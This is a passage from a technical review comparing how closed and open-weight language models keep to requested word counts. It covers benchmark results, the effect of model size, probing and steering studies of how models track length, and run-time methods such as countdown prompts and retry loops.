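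The gap shrinks when near misses count. This comparison uses four of the six closed models and two of the open-weight ones, all of which were also tested with a range of 8 to 12 words. On exact counts, the closed models average 55.5% and the open-weight ones 30.5%, a gap of 25 points. On the range, they average 91.9% and 84.4%, a gap of less than 8 points. Much of the difference between these models therefore seems to come from answers that are a word or two off. A company that fills a fixed-width field might care about such misses, but most people who ask for ten words probably wouldn't. The comparison leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored zero on the range. If that score is genuine, including it lowers the closed average on the range to 73.5%, below the open-weight one.

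### Caps and ranges on newer models

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* is one of the few studies that balances the two groups, with four models in each. Each model answered every question, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, five times under each cap. The average lengths in words were:

| Model | Kind | Cap 50 | Cap 100 | Cap 150 | Cap 200 | Cap 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
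| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 49 | 94 | 141 | 190 | 881 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 48 | 96 | 142 | 190 | 732 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 45 | 92 | 140 | 185 | 504 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 44 | 92 | 133 | 168 | 587 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | open-weight | 43 | 86 | 126 | 163 | 571 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 42 | 88 | 120 | 146 | 612 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 41 | 83 | 117 | 143 | 442 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 36 | 63 | 88 | 107 | 280 |

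Closed and open-weight models alternate almost perfectly down the table. Under the 200-word cap, the closed models average 157 words and the open-weight models 166. The study labels Qwen3.7-Plus as open-weight, which may be wrong because *How Are Citations Wrong?* lists the similarly named Qwen-3.6-Plus as closed. Moving Qwen3.7-Plus to the closed group changes each average by less than two words.

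These averages don't show how often each model broke a cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 49 words when capped at 50, probably went over more often than Grok 4, which averaged 36. The table does support the narrower conclusion that recent closed and open-weight models shorten their answers to suit a cap, and that how much they shorten them depends more on the model than on whether its weights are public.

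Pass rates are available for word ranges. Ghiasvand and colleagues collected 3,681 photograph critiques from each model using a prompt that asked for 50 to 150 words. A second prompt kept that range but added a list of aspects to consider, such as lighting and composition. GPT-5.5 is the only closed model in the study.

| Model | Within range, plain prompt | Within range, with list of aspects |
|---|---|---|
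| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 91.3% | 81.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 86.8% | 33.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46.6% | 22.1% |

Kimi K2.6's longest critique ran to 152 words, so its 100% is a rounded figure. Still, two open-weight models matched the closed one, even though Kimi K2.6 passed only 34.3% of the time in WISE. Strong models can easily stay within a range a hundred words wide, so the tie is weak evidence of how well they meet exact targets.

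The weaker models differed more from each other when the word range was tighter. When the prompt asked for 20 to 45 words, Gemma 4 31B averaged 37 words and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B averaged 97. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 on the tighter ranges, so these results can't be compared with a closed model's.

The clearest recent case of a closed model doing worse is MA-Bench, where Claude Fable 5.1 broke the cap more than twice as often as the open-weight Kimi K3. This result covers only one task and one pair of models, but Claude Fable 5.1 is a flagship closed model, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that closed models as a group keep to caps better.

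Closed models are no longer clearly better at following instructions in general, either. Goldstein and colleagues asked 17 models to write documents that met requirements on language, keywords, emoji, capital letters and content. Kimi K3 scored highest overall (0.90 out of 1), followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.87) and GPT-5.5 (0.84). Kimi K3's lead over GPT-5.5 was larger on requirements that applied to the whole document, as word limits usually do (0.84 against 0.71). None of the requirements was a word limit, though, and a model can meet requirements like these and still miss a word limit.

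### Opposite results for the same model

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, is near the bottom of LIFEBench's table but at the top in *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025). *Plan-and-Write* asked six models to summarize Amazon's 2023 shareholder letter in exactly 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 words, with five attempts at each length. It tested two plain prompts and some more elaborate ones.

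When asked to "Summarize this document into exactly N words", Llama 3.1 70B missed the word count by 3.7% on average. The next best model, the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, missed by 14.1%, and Mistral Large was last at 32.8%. When "Transform" replaced "Summarize" in the prompt, Llama's error fell to 2.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose to 26.8%. In LIFEBench, Llama missed by 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 30%.

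Differences in the tasks may explain this conflict. Every Plan-and-Write result is based on 40 summaries of one English document, while each model's exact-target score in LIFEBench is based on 3,600 prompts. Half of those prompts are in Chinese, where most models tend to overshoot, and the longest target is 8,192 words. A few runaway outputs don't explain the conflict, because Llama's length score, which limits the effect of such outputs, is also poor at 42.4.

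*BELLMAN* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for that reading. It tested a later Llama of the same size, Llama-3.3 70B, on summaries of 100 English research papers. Only GPT-4o's typical length was closer to the length requested. Llama models of this size may be good at English summaries of moderate length and worse at other tasks.

Even so, the 2.7% figure is surprisingly low. Llama would have to come within about half a word of a 20-word target, or offset larger misses there with nearly perfect results at other lengths, including some in the thousands. Akinfaderin and colleagues also contradict themselves about long targets. They report in their results that most models did better from 500 words up, but in their limitations that adherence declined beyond 500. LIFEBench's result is the safer guide to Llama's behaviour across many tasks, though it may understate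 how well Llama keeps to word limits when summarizing English reports.

### Model size as a rival explanation

If larger models are better at producing a requested length, closed models could look better just because testers tend to compare their flagships with small open-weight models that fit on a single machine. LIFEBench's four smallest general-purpose models show how strongly the choice of models can affect an average.

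Reddy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the effect of model size. They were building a system that requests shorter answers when its servers are overloaded, so they first tested whether models follow such requests. They asked each model to summarize every paper in "N words", ten times at each length from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 50, and fitted a curve to the median lengths. Within a family, larger models generally followed the requested length more closely. Across families, GPT-4o came closest, followed by Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B.

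A curve of median lengths shows whether a model adjusts its output to the number in the prompt, but not how reliably it meets that number. A model whose summaries ranged from 300 to 700 words could have a median of exactly 500. The results are also graphed without pass rates, so they can't show how much a given increase in model size improves compliance.

LIFEBench's scores allow a rough check, and they suggest that size helps mainly at the lower end:

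- From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B, the exact-target score rises from 37.3 to 50.6.
- From Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B, it rises from 38.1 to 42.4.
- From Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, it falls from 57.6 to 52.1.
- From GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, which is presumably larger, it falls from 51.9 to 49.1.

The third comparison is ambiguous because Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its weights for any one token, fewer than Qwen3-32B does. "Size" can mean either the total number of weights or the number used per token, and nobody has established which one matters for keeping to a word limit.

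A newer model can score higher than a much larger model from an earlier generation. Qwen3-32B scored 7 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B with less than half the weights. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 27 points higher than o1-mini, though the sizes of both are unknown. The Qwen improvement must come from something other than the number of weights, most likely training, but the scores don't show which part of training.

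Ghiasvand and colleagues conclude that more capable models adhere better to word limits. This holds for their top four models, but less consistently for the small ones. Qwen2-VL-7B stayed within range almost twice as often as the larger Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Their claim that the prompt matters less than capability is true only of the strongest models. Adding a list of aspects to the prompt cut InternVL3-8B's adherence from 86.8% to 33.5%.

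Size is therefore a good explanation for the gap in LIFEBench but a poor one for the gap in WISE. It is also compatible with the three usual explanations, since a larger model may make better use of the same training examples and its maker may spend more on post-training.

### Published explanations and the missing test

None of these length studies attributes a gap between closed and open-weight models to fine-tuning objectives, training data or alignment. Their explanations apply to both groups. Zhang and colleagues say that models track poorly how much they have written, struggle with long inputs, and refuse or otherwise avoid long tasks. Reddy and colleagues emphasize model size. Akinfaderin and colleagues come closest to a training explanation, suggesting that some models may have developed strong length control during training. However, their example, Llama 3.1 70B, is an open-weight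 model, and their only evidence about its training is its scores.

Published claims that closed models do better because of better data, post-training or investment in alignment are about other tasks, so they apply to word limits only by analogy. Of the results here, only the wide gap in WISE seems to need such an explanation, and that gap is confined to answers of 12 words or fewer.

A direct test would need two models of the same size and date that differ in one part of their training. Researchers can't set this up with closed models, because the makers usually don't publish the size, the data or the training objective. The best figure Reddy and colleagues could cite for GPT-4o's size was an outside projection of 1.7 trillion weights.

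Release dates are easier to find, but those of the models being compared rarely match. LIFEBench compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from 2023. Open-weight models stay available after newer ones appear, and researchers can run the small ones cheaply, so the open-weight side of a comparison tends to include more old and small models.

The choice of models can also tilt a comparison toward open-weight models. In the test by Goldstein and colleagues, the ten closed models average 0.72 and the seven open-weight ones 0.78, but the closed group includes Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models named "nano", all of which score 0.65 or less. The difference does not show that publishing a model's weights makes it follow instructions better, and the same caution applies to the 7-point gap in LIFEBench.

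A larger survey of word limits could compare models of similar age and, among the open-weight ones, similar size. This is feasible, since Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025), in *When Models Can't Follow*, ran 256 models through a single service on 20 short instruction-following tests in one day. A larger survey still couldn't show how closed models were trained.

Open-weight models allow comparisons in which size stays fixed and training changes. LIFEBench includes two such pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B with their LongWriter versions, which were adapted for long texts. At 8,192 words, the LongWriter versions scored 22 and 32 points more than the originals. Averaged over all ten lengths, however, the exact-target score rose by only 2.2 points for the GLM version and fell by 6.2 for the Llama version.

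## How a model tracks length while it writes

A benchmark score shows that a model missed a word count, but not why. To write 500 words, a model has to register the number, choose content that will fill about that length, keep some estimate of how much it has written, and make the end-of-text token likely at the right moment. Nobody has shown that models have a separate mechanism for each of these parts of the task, but the list helps to sort their errors.

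### Where each step can fail

Reading the number is probably the easiest step, but it sometimes fails. In WISE, a change of wording led some models to answer in one or two words when the prompt asked for more. Input length can also matter. For LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues cut documents to three sizes (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000) and asked models to continue them at a set length. Length scores fell markedly as the input grew for 21 of the 26 models. The experiment can't show whether the longer input made the number harder to pick out or disrupted a later step.

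Planning matters most on long requests. A model that has chosen a thousand words' worth of content has little left to write at word 1,001, however well it counts. The average lengths of three models' English answers to exact targets, calculated from LIFEBench's average deviations, suggest that long requests fail in different ways:

| Words requested | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
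| 128 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 256 | 260 | 290 | 260 |
| 512 | 480 | 560 | 520 |
| 1,024 | 890 | 950 | 1,100 |
| 2,048 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 2,600 | 1,000 | 4,300 |
| 8,192 | 4,300 | 980 | 1,600 |

As the target rose, Claude's answers got longer but fell further short of it, which would happen if the model overestimated how much it had written. GPT-4o wrote roughly 1,000 words whether the prompt asked for 1,024 or 8,192, which looks more like a limit on how much content it plans than a counting error. o3-mini averaged about 4,300 words when asked for 4,096 but only 1,600 when asked for 8,192, so it was able to write more than it did at the higher target. Refusals and outlines in place of the full text may explain part of that drop.

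A model's running estimate of length can be wrong because the model processes tokens, while the user sets the limit in words. Small errors also add up, so a model that undercounts every paragraph by 5% will overshoot a 1,000-word target by about 50 words.

A model can count its words perfectly and still miss the target. If its sentences vary in length but average about 20 words, and it stops at the sentence end nearest the target, it will typically miss by around 5 words. That is 5% of a 100-word target but only 0.5% of a 1,000-word one. To hit 100 words reliably, the model has to fit its last sentence to the number of words left. In WISE, where targets were 5 to 12 words, the whole answer was usually a single sentence, so the model had to fit that sentence to the target from the start.

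### What models report about their own length

The simplest way to test a model's estimate of how much it has written is to ask for it. Zhang and colleagues gave models 60 LIFEBench tasks at lengths from 128 to 8,192 words. They told each model to finish by stating how many words it had written, "rather than the instructed target", and compared that number with a program's count.

Models tended to overshoot short targets and underestimate how much they had written. With long targets, they tended to undershoot and overestimate. Their reported counts were consistently closer to the requested length than the real counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat was the extreme case, reporting the requested number regardless of how much it had written.

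Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor length awareness may partly explain why models miss their targets. The pattern fits, because a model that undercounts will write too much. But the same pattern would appear if models missed the target for another reason and then reported a number close to the one in the prompt. A model that writes 160 words when asked for 128 and reports 135 may have undercounted as it wrote, or it may have produced a number near 128 without counting. The second explanation is the easiest one for GLM-4-9B-Chat's reports, but not for those of o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because both consistently reported too few words. If they did so even when they fell short of a long target, they can't have been repeating the number in the prompt.

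The most accurate reports came from o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four are closed models, and three of them had the highest scores on exact targets. This is weak evidence that closed models may track length better. The open-weight Qwen3-32B beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning on exact targets, though it was not singled out for accurate reports.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues measured how well models track length during writing instead of afterwards by telling them to insert a marker after every 100 words. At short and moderate target lengths, most models placed the markers about 100 words apart. On longer texts, some became inaccurate, and Qwen2.5-7B's intervals ranged from 50 to 800 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning kept the intervals accurate at every length tested, up to 8,192 words. Yet o3-mini's English answers to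 the ordinary 8,192-word requests were 80% too short on average, so poor counting probably contributed little to that shortfall.

### Estimation errors and length errors

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested three small open-weight models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models summarized US government reports to random target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. In a separate request, the researchers gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how many tokens it contained. Separating the requests presumably gave the model less opportunity to repeat the target.

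For all three models, the average error in the estimate grew with the length of the summary, as did the average gap between its length and the target. The estimates also got worse with length when the unit was words or sentences. Xiao and colleagues conclude that tracking length is important for controlling it.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study measures errors in tokens rather than percentages. A model that is always 10% off will be off by 10 tokens at 100 tokens and by 40 at 400. Estimation errors and length errors would therefore rise together on longer texts even if neither affected the other.

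Comparing units within one model is more informative. Llama estimated the number of words in its summaries much better than the number of tokens, and it was also better at hitting word targets. With targets of 100 to 400 in each unit, it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens. This agrees with Retkowski and Waibel's finding that an earlier Llama of the same size did far better with words than with tokens. But Qwen3-8B missed by 61 words and 52 tokens on the same government reports, so the advantage isn't universal.

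Llama's result also suggests how the model controls length. It is more likely to have learned roughly how much content goes into a 200-word summary, since people usually state lengths in words, than to be counting tokens. That would help with both estimating lengths and writing to them. The model's architecture does supply information about each token's position, but if the model used this to count tokens and decide when to stop, tokens should be the easier unit.

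### Length information inside the model

A model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A mechanism called attention lets the model use the hidden states of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Researchers look for length information in the hidden states by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict something such as the final length from those states alone.

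An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Similarly, someone could predict a lorry's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the noise would not slow the lorry down.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, studied Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models as they shortened single sentences. One prompt set no length, another gave the number of tokens to delete, and a third, called "Priming", also gave the original length and the number of tokens to keep. The researchers recorded the models' hidden values as they wrote and trained a probe to predict each token's position in the output from those values. They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in position that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect.

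The output of attention in the second layer gave the best predictions, with R² usually above 0.9. But the probe predicted the number of tokens written so far, not the number of words or the final length. The prompt made little difference. For Llama-3-8B, R² was 0.98 both with no length request and with the most detailed one. The hidden states therefore reflect the model's position in the text whether or not the prompt asks for a length, which is unsurprising because the architecture gives the model position information.

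The LARFT paper also looks for the final length inside the model. It is mainly about a training method that combines a reward for hitting the target with practice in counting, but Zhang and colleagues also probed the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training. They used 100 LIFEBench prompts in English and Chinese, with targets of 128 to 512 words. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, to predict the actual length of the answer.

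At the first generated token, the probes could predict almost nothing about the final length from the early layers, but their accuracy rose sharply at around layer 10. At the last token, where the final length is also the length written so far, they were accurate from layer 2. Zhang and colleagues interpret the first result as planning and the second as awareness of length. Their trained model gave the highest correlations overall at both points.

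Both results have a simpler possible explanation. The prompts stated the target, and models usually write more when asked for 512 words than when asked for 128. A probe that detected only the requested number would predict the final length fairly well, so the signal at layer 10 could come from the target in the prompt rather than from planning. The signal at layer 2 could be token position, which Moon and colleagues found in the same part of their models.

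*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the first problem, because most of its prompts don't request a length. It tested probes on three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using seven sets of tasks. On school mathematics problems, a probe reading Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the end of the prompt missed the response's final length by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. A simple predictor that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary missed by about 51, so roughly half of the probe's advantage over the median guess may come from surface features of the question.

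They also trained a probe to predict, after every token, how many tokens were left. Its average error on the same problems was 37 tokens, compared with 44 for a countdown from the initial estimate. The hidden states therefore gain information about where the answer will end as the model writes it. An error of 37 tokens is still large for answers that averaged 227, and a model with no better estimate would rarely hit an exact target.

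The estimate could also rise. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in the middle of a solution, usually a sign that it was about to reconsider, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. At comparable points without the word, it fell by about one token. The increase might reflect the extra work to come, or the probe may have learned to associate "Wait" with long answers.

Other work casts doubt on how far ahead models plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that hidden states at the start of step-by-step reasoning rarely predicted its length reliably. Two tasks seemed to be exceptions, but on those the length of the reasoning depended on the length of the input, which a model can register without planning. On a task where it depended instead on the path between two points in a network, the predictions were poor. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin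 and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that how far ahead models plan varies with the task, and that models' predictions draw mostly on recent computation.

Some of the disagreement is about what to call planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) applies the term to any non-trivial prediction of the coming answer from the prompt's hidden states. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the term because their results don't show that the model uses the estimate. The stricter usage is better here, since a probe could predict a long answer just because that kind of question usually gets one.

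### Evidence from changing the model

To find out whether an internal signal affects length, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the text. Moon and colleagues did this with hidden units, the individual numbers in a hidden state. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, they ranked the 5,120 units in the second layer's attention output by how well each predicted the step number. No single unit predicted it well; the best had an R² of 0.38 with the Priming prompt and 0.11 when the prompt set no length. The researchers then multiplied the highest-ranked units by a fixed factor while the model wrote.

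In one example, the model normally shortened a 22-word sentence about a footballer to seven words: "Armenian midfielder may miss match against Russia." Multiplying the top ten units by 10 gave a six-word summary, and multiplying them by −10 gave a 19-word summary that restored the player's name and the source of the news. Doing the same to the ten lowest-ranked units left the summary unchanged. This makes it less likely that the length changed merely because the layer was disturbed, although the lowest-ranked units may have little effect on anything.

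This is causal evidence, but it covers few models. Without fine-tuning, the method worked on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B but did not control length effectively in the tested models with grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design used in the Llama 3 family. After fine-tuning on the summarization task, it worked on those models too, but the fine-tuning may have created their dependence on these units. Even in Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning, positive factors shortened the text only with the Priming prompt.

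Merzouk and colleagues changed a whole pattern of activity instead of a few units. While Llama-3.1-8B solved mathematics problems, they took the pattern that their probe associated with a longer remaining text and added it to the hidden states at layer 24, or subtracted it from them. Answers averaged 227 tokens without the change, 155 with the strongest subtraction they considered usable, and 283 with the strongest usable addition. The same change was unreliable at earlier layers. A moderate addition made answers shorter at layer 8, and at layer 16 it made most of them run until they hit the token limit.

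The researchers caution that although changing the pattern can change the length, the unaltered model may not use the pattern to decide when to stop. To test that, they would have to remove or replace the natural activity and see whether length control suffers. They also didn't try adding a random pattern of the same strength, so the effect may not be specific to the pattern they found.

Training a model to count the words in finished text is evidently not enough to improve its control of length. For LARFT, Zhang and colleagues trained four models only on this task, with no reward for hitting a target, and the models' LIFEBench scores barely moved. Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 40.9 to 40.7. By contrast, models usually came closer to the target when Xiao and colleagues had software insert the correct running count after each sentence. This suggests that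 a poor running estimate is a cause of missed targets, at least in small models.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

Outsiders can ask a closed model for a word count or for a marker every 100 words, but they can't probe or alter its hidden states. All the internal evidence above therefore comes from open-weight models. Most of them are small, though Moon and colleagues also probed Llama-2-70B.

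With open weights, a researcher could also test the last step directly by recording the probability of the end-of-text token after every sentence and checking whether it rises as the text approaches the requested length. If it rose at the wrong word count, the model's running estimate would probably be at fault. If it hardly changed with the requested length, the problem would lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the model processed that number or in what it learned about when to stop.

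Without such tests, outsiders can't tell why o3-mini and the Claude models reported their lengths so accurately in LIFEBench. These models may have better internal estimates, or they may have learned to count explicitly in the text they write. The internal studies don't help show which, because they include no closed models.

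## Reasoning, prompts and retries at run time

The same model can do much better or worse on a word limit depending on how someone runs it. It can draft and count before it answers, number its words as it writes, receive a running count from other software, or try again after a miss. These methods don't change the weights, but they all require extra text or time. A hosted product may use some of them by default, while a downloaded model uses only those its user sets up, so a test comparing the two can easily measure differences in setup rather than in the models.

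### Drafting and counting before the answer

Zhang and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning for LIFEBench requests for 16, 1,024 and 8,192 words. The model wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words, and revised the draft or started again if the count was wrong. They conclude that this helped only partly with short requests and failed with longer ones.

One reason is that the model can miscount its draft, as it did with the 1,088-word story that it counted as exactly 1,024. Another is the length of the working, which for that story was almost six times the length requested. At the same ratio, an 8,192-word text would need about 47,000 words of working, and the working and text together probably wouldn't fit in the 65,536 tokens that LIFEBench allowed.

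The benchmark's averages don't quite match the case study. When asked for exactly 8,192 English words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 6,000 with reasoning and 4,300 without. At 1,024 words, reasoning made little difference (860 words with it, 890 without). At 16 words, reasoning moved the average further from the target, from 23 to 27. A few very long answers could account for that rise, but the model's score on requests for at most 16 words also fell, from 90.5 to 84.7. Reasoning seems to have helped most on the longest requests, perhaps because the model planned more content, even if it couldn't count the words.

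LIFEBench has six pairs of models with and without reasoning. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it:

| Pair | Exact target | Average miss | Cap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 → 61.3 | 30% → 33% | 96.8 → 96.5 | 90.1 → 93.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 → 57.7 | 22% → 23% | 95.6 → 89.9 | 90.3 → 89.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 → 50.6 | 23% → 29% | 99.9 → 97.8 | 89.3 → 85.7 |
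| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 → 57.8 | 19% → 23% | 97.2 → 93.0 | 87.4 → 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 → 44.0 | 36% → 53% | 95.2 → 90.2 | 84.7 → 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.3 → 47.7 | 27% → 36% | 96.7 → 93.8 | 79.7 → 74.1 |

The exact-target score rose by almost 6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, barely changed for Qwen3-32B, and fell by more than 4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the average miss grew and the cap score fell in all six pairs. A model's exact-target score can rise along with its average miss if it hits the target more often but occasionally runs far over, because extreme outputs affect the average more.

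Only the Claude and Qwen3 pairs compare one model with its reasoning mode on and off. DeepSeek-R1 is the same size as DeepSeek-V3 but went through different post-training, so its 6.6-point deficit may be unrelated to reasoning. Google and ByteDance also released the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Doubao as separate models.

Xie and Lee found a similar pattern when they requested passages of 1 to 1,000 words. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B hit the exact length 5.6% of the time, up from 0.6%, but its average miss grew from 49% to 68%. For the small Qwen3-4B, exact hits rose from 0.6% to 1.8%, but the average miss rose from 108% to 1,606%, which suggests that some outputs ran far too long. OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed reasoning model, did far better, with 41.6% exact hits and an average miss of 4%. Reasoning alone can't explain this result, since OpenAI's earlier o1-mini also reasons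 and scored only 48.3 on LIFEBench's exact targets.

### Counting in the visible text

Xie and Lee's countdown prompt moves the counting into the answer. Asked for five words, a model following it might write:

`<5>The <4>shop <3>opens <2>at <1>nine. <0>`

The model writes the target number as a marker, adds one word, writes the next lower number, adds another word, and stops at zero. A program then deletes the markers, leaving only the text, such as "The shop opens at nine." The prompt forbids skipped or repeated numbers, two markers in a row and any text after the zero, and it includes examples of these errors. At each step the model only has to read the last marker and subtract one, so it doesn't need to estimate how much it has written.

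The numbers fall by one at a time because models lose count quickly. When Xie and Lee showed 11 models single sentences and asked how many "tokens" each contained, accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words but below 20% for those of ten. These results may understate the models' ability to count, because the correct answer was the number of words, not tokens.

These are the shares of English answers that were exactly the requested length. MT-Bench-LI is a set of 175 varied questions, each with a word count attached.

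| Model | Kind | Free passages, plain | Free passages, countdown | MT-Bench-LI, plain | MT-Bench-LI, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 1.9% | 94.2% | 9.7% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 0.7% | 86.8% | 8.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | open-weight | 0.6% | 83.1% | 4.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 1.3% | 78.0% | 7.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 2.3% | 75.9% | 5.1% | 32.0% |
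| Qwen3-8B | open-weight | 0.6% | 72.1% | 2.3% | 40.6% |
| o4-mini | closed | 41.6% | 51.2% | 46.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | open-weight | 0.6% | 49.7% | 4.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | closed | 1.6% | 38.9% | 6.3% | 33.1% |

With the plain prompt, every model here except o4-mini almost always missed the exact length of the free passages. Two open-weight models beat GPT-4o on both tests when prompted with the countdown. For most of these models, the prompt mattered far more than whether the weights were public.

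The paper's headline figure is less reliable. Its abstract reports that the countdown raised GPT-4.1 from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, but the results table gives 9.7% and 74.9%. The abstract's figures may be the ones for news summaries, which an appendix lists as 30.4% and 96.0%. However, a table in the main text gives 72.3%, not 30.4%, for the plain prompt on news summaries. The countdown clearly helps GPT-4.1, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

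The method also fails badly at times. On MT-Bench-LI, Qwen3-8B hit the exact length far more often with the countdown, but its average miss grew from 23 words to 464. On the free passages, o4-mini's average miss rose from 4% to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that the countdown resembled a request to reveal the model's hidden reasoning. In Chinese, where the countdown counts characters, GPT-4.1 reached 53.7% and DeepSeek-V3 only 1.0%, while o4-mini fell from 72.3% to 18.0%.

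Long texts also remain difficult. On LIFEBench's exact targets, which go up to 8,192 words, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's length score from 62.9 to 85.9, but only 39.1% of its answers were exactly the requested length.

The countdown needs a marker for every word, so if a marker such as `<347>` takes three tokens, the reply uses roughly three times as many tokens as the finished text. Counting down can also lower quality. On MT-Bench-LI, GPT-4.1's average rating from an AI judge fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10. When the model first wrote a draft without the countdown and then rewrote it with the countdown in the same reply, the rating rose to 5.33, but the share of replies with exactly the requested word count dropped to 66.9%.

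*Plan-and-Write*, by Akinfaderin and colleagues, also has the model count in its output, but the model counts upwards and then writes a clean copy. One prompt tells the model to number each word ("1 First", "2 word") until it reaches the target, then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. The other asks for an outline and a draft, which the model expands while counting "1, 2, 3..." up to the target. In both cases a program keeps only the final version. Nothing forces the model to copy every word, so the final version can still be the wrong length even if the count in the draft was accurate.

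On summaries of Amazon's shareholder letter, the better counting prompt beat the better plain prompt for four of the six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved most, with its average miss falling from 14.1% to 8.8%. Claude 3 Haiku's fell only from 13.0% to 12.0%, which could be chance with 40 summaries per prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model with a plain prompt, got slightly worse, as did Mistral Large.

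For stories about a boy who finds a magical book, five of the six models did better with the plain prompt than with the structured one, which raised one model's average miss from 20% to 84%. Akinfaderin and colleagues suggest that planning and counting work better for condensing a text than for inventing one. But the structured story prompt printed in the paper asks for an outline, proportionate plot development and exactly N words, without ever telling the model to count them. The reversal may therefore come from the missing instruction to count rather than from the type of writing.

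On the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, a structured prompt took 57% longer than a plain one and barely changed the average miss from the requested length, which went from 28.1% to 28.0%.

### A running count from other software

Xiao and colleagues use a program to track length while the model writes. Whenever the model finishes a sentence, the program pauses it, counts the words, tokens or sentences so far, and inserts a short note giving the total before the model continues. The prompt explains these notes in advance. Pausing only at the end of a sentence avoids breaking the flow of the text, but the model has to estimate the length of each new sentence without help.

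They tried this with the same three small models, on government reports and on short biographies, with targets of 100 to 400 words. The table shows how often the text came within 10 words of the target:

| Model | Reports, plain | Reports, running count | Biographies, plain | Biographies, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 38.5% | 29.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1% | 47.5% | 8.6% | 73.7% |
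| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% | 43.2% | 10.2% | 45.2% |

The gains are large, but even with a correct count after every sentence, these models missed by more than 10 words on over half of the reports.

The running count did little harm to the quality of the summaries, as rated by DeepSeek-V3. On ELI5, a collection of general questions that call for long explanations, Qwen3-8B's rating fell from 8.06 to 7.50 with word targets and from 7.83 to 6.78 with token targets. Xiao and colleagues observe that the model sometimes reached the target length but gave a worse answer. Adding a worked example to the prompt restored the rating in the token test, but in the report summaries it cut Qwen3-8B's rate of near hits with word targets from 47.5% to 17.3%.

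Stopping after every sentence also disrupts batching, the practice of generating many users' answers together. Xiao and colleagues expect this to cause delays in large services.

### Checking the count and trying again

A simpler program counts the words once the answer is complete and, if the answer breaks the limit, prompts the model to correct it. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in a system that answers patients' questions from their hospital notes in at most 75 words. The system ran on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both closed reasoning models. When an answer broke the word limit or another formal requirement, the program sent it back with the specific error named, up to five times.

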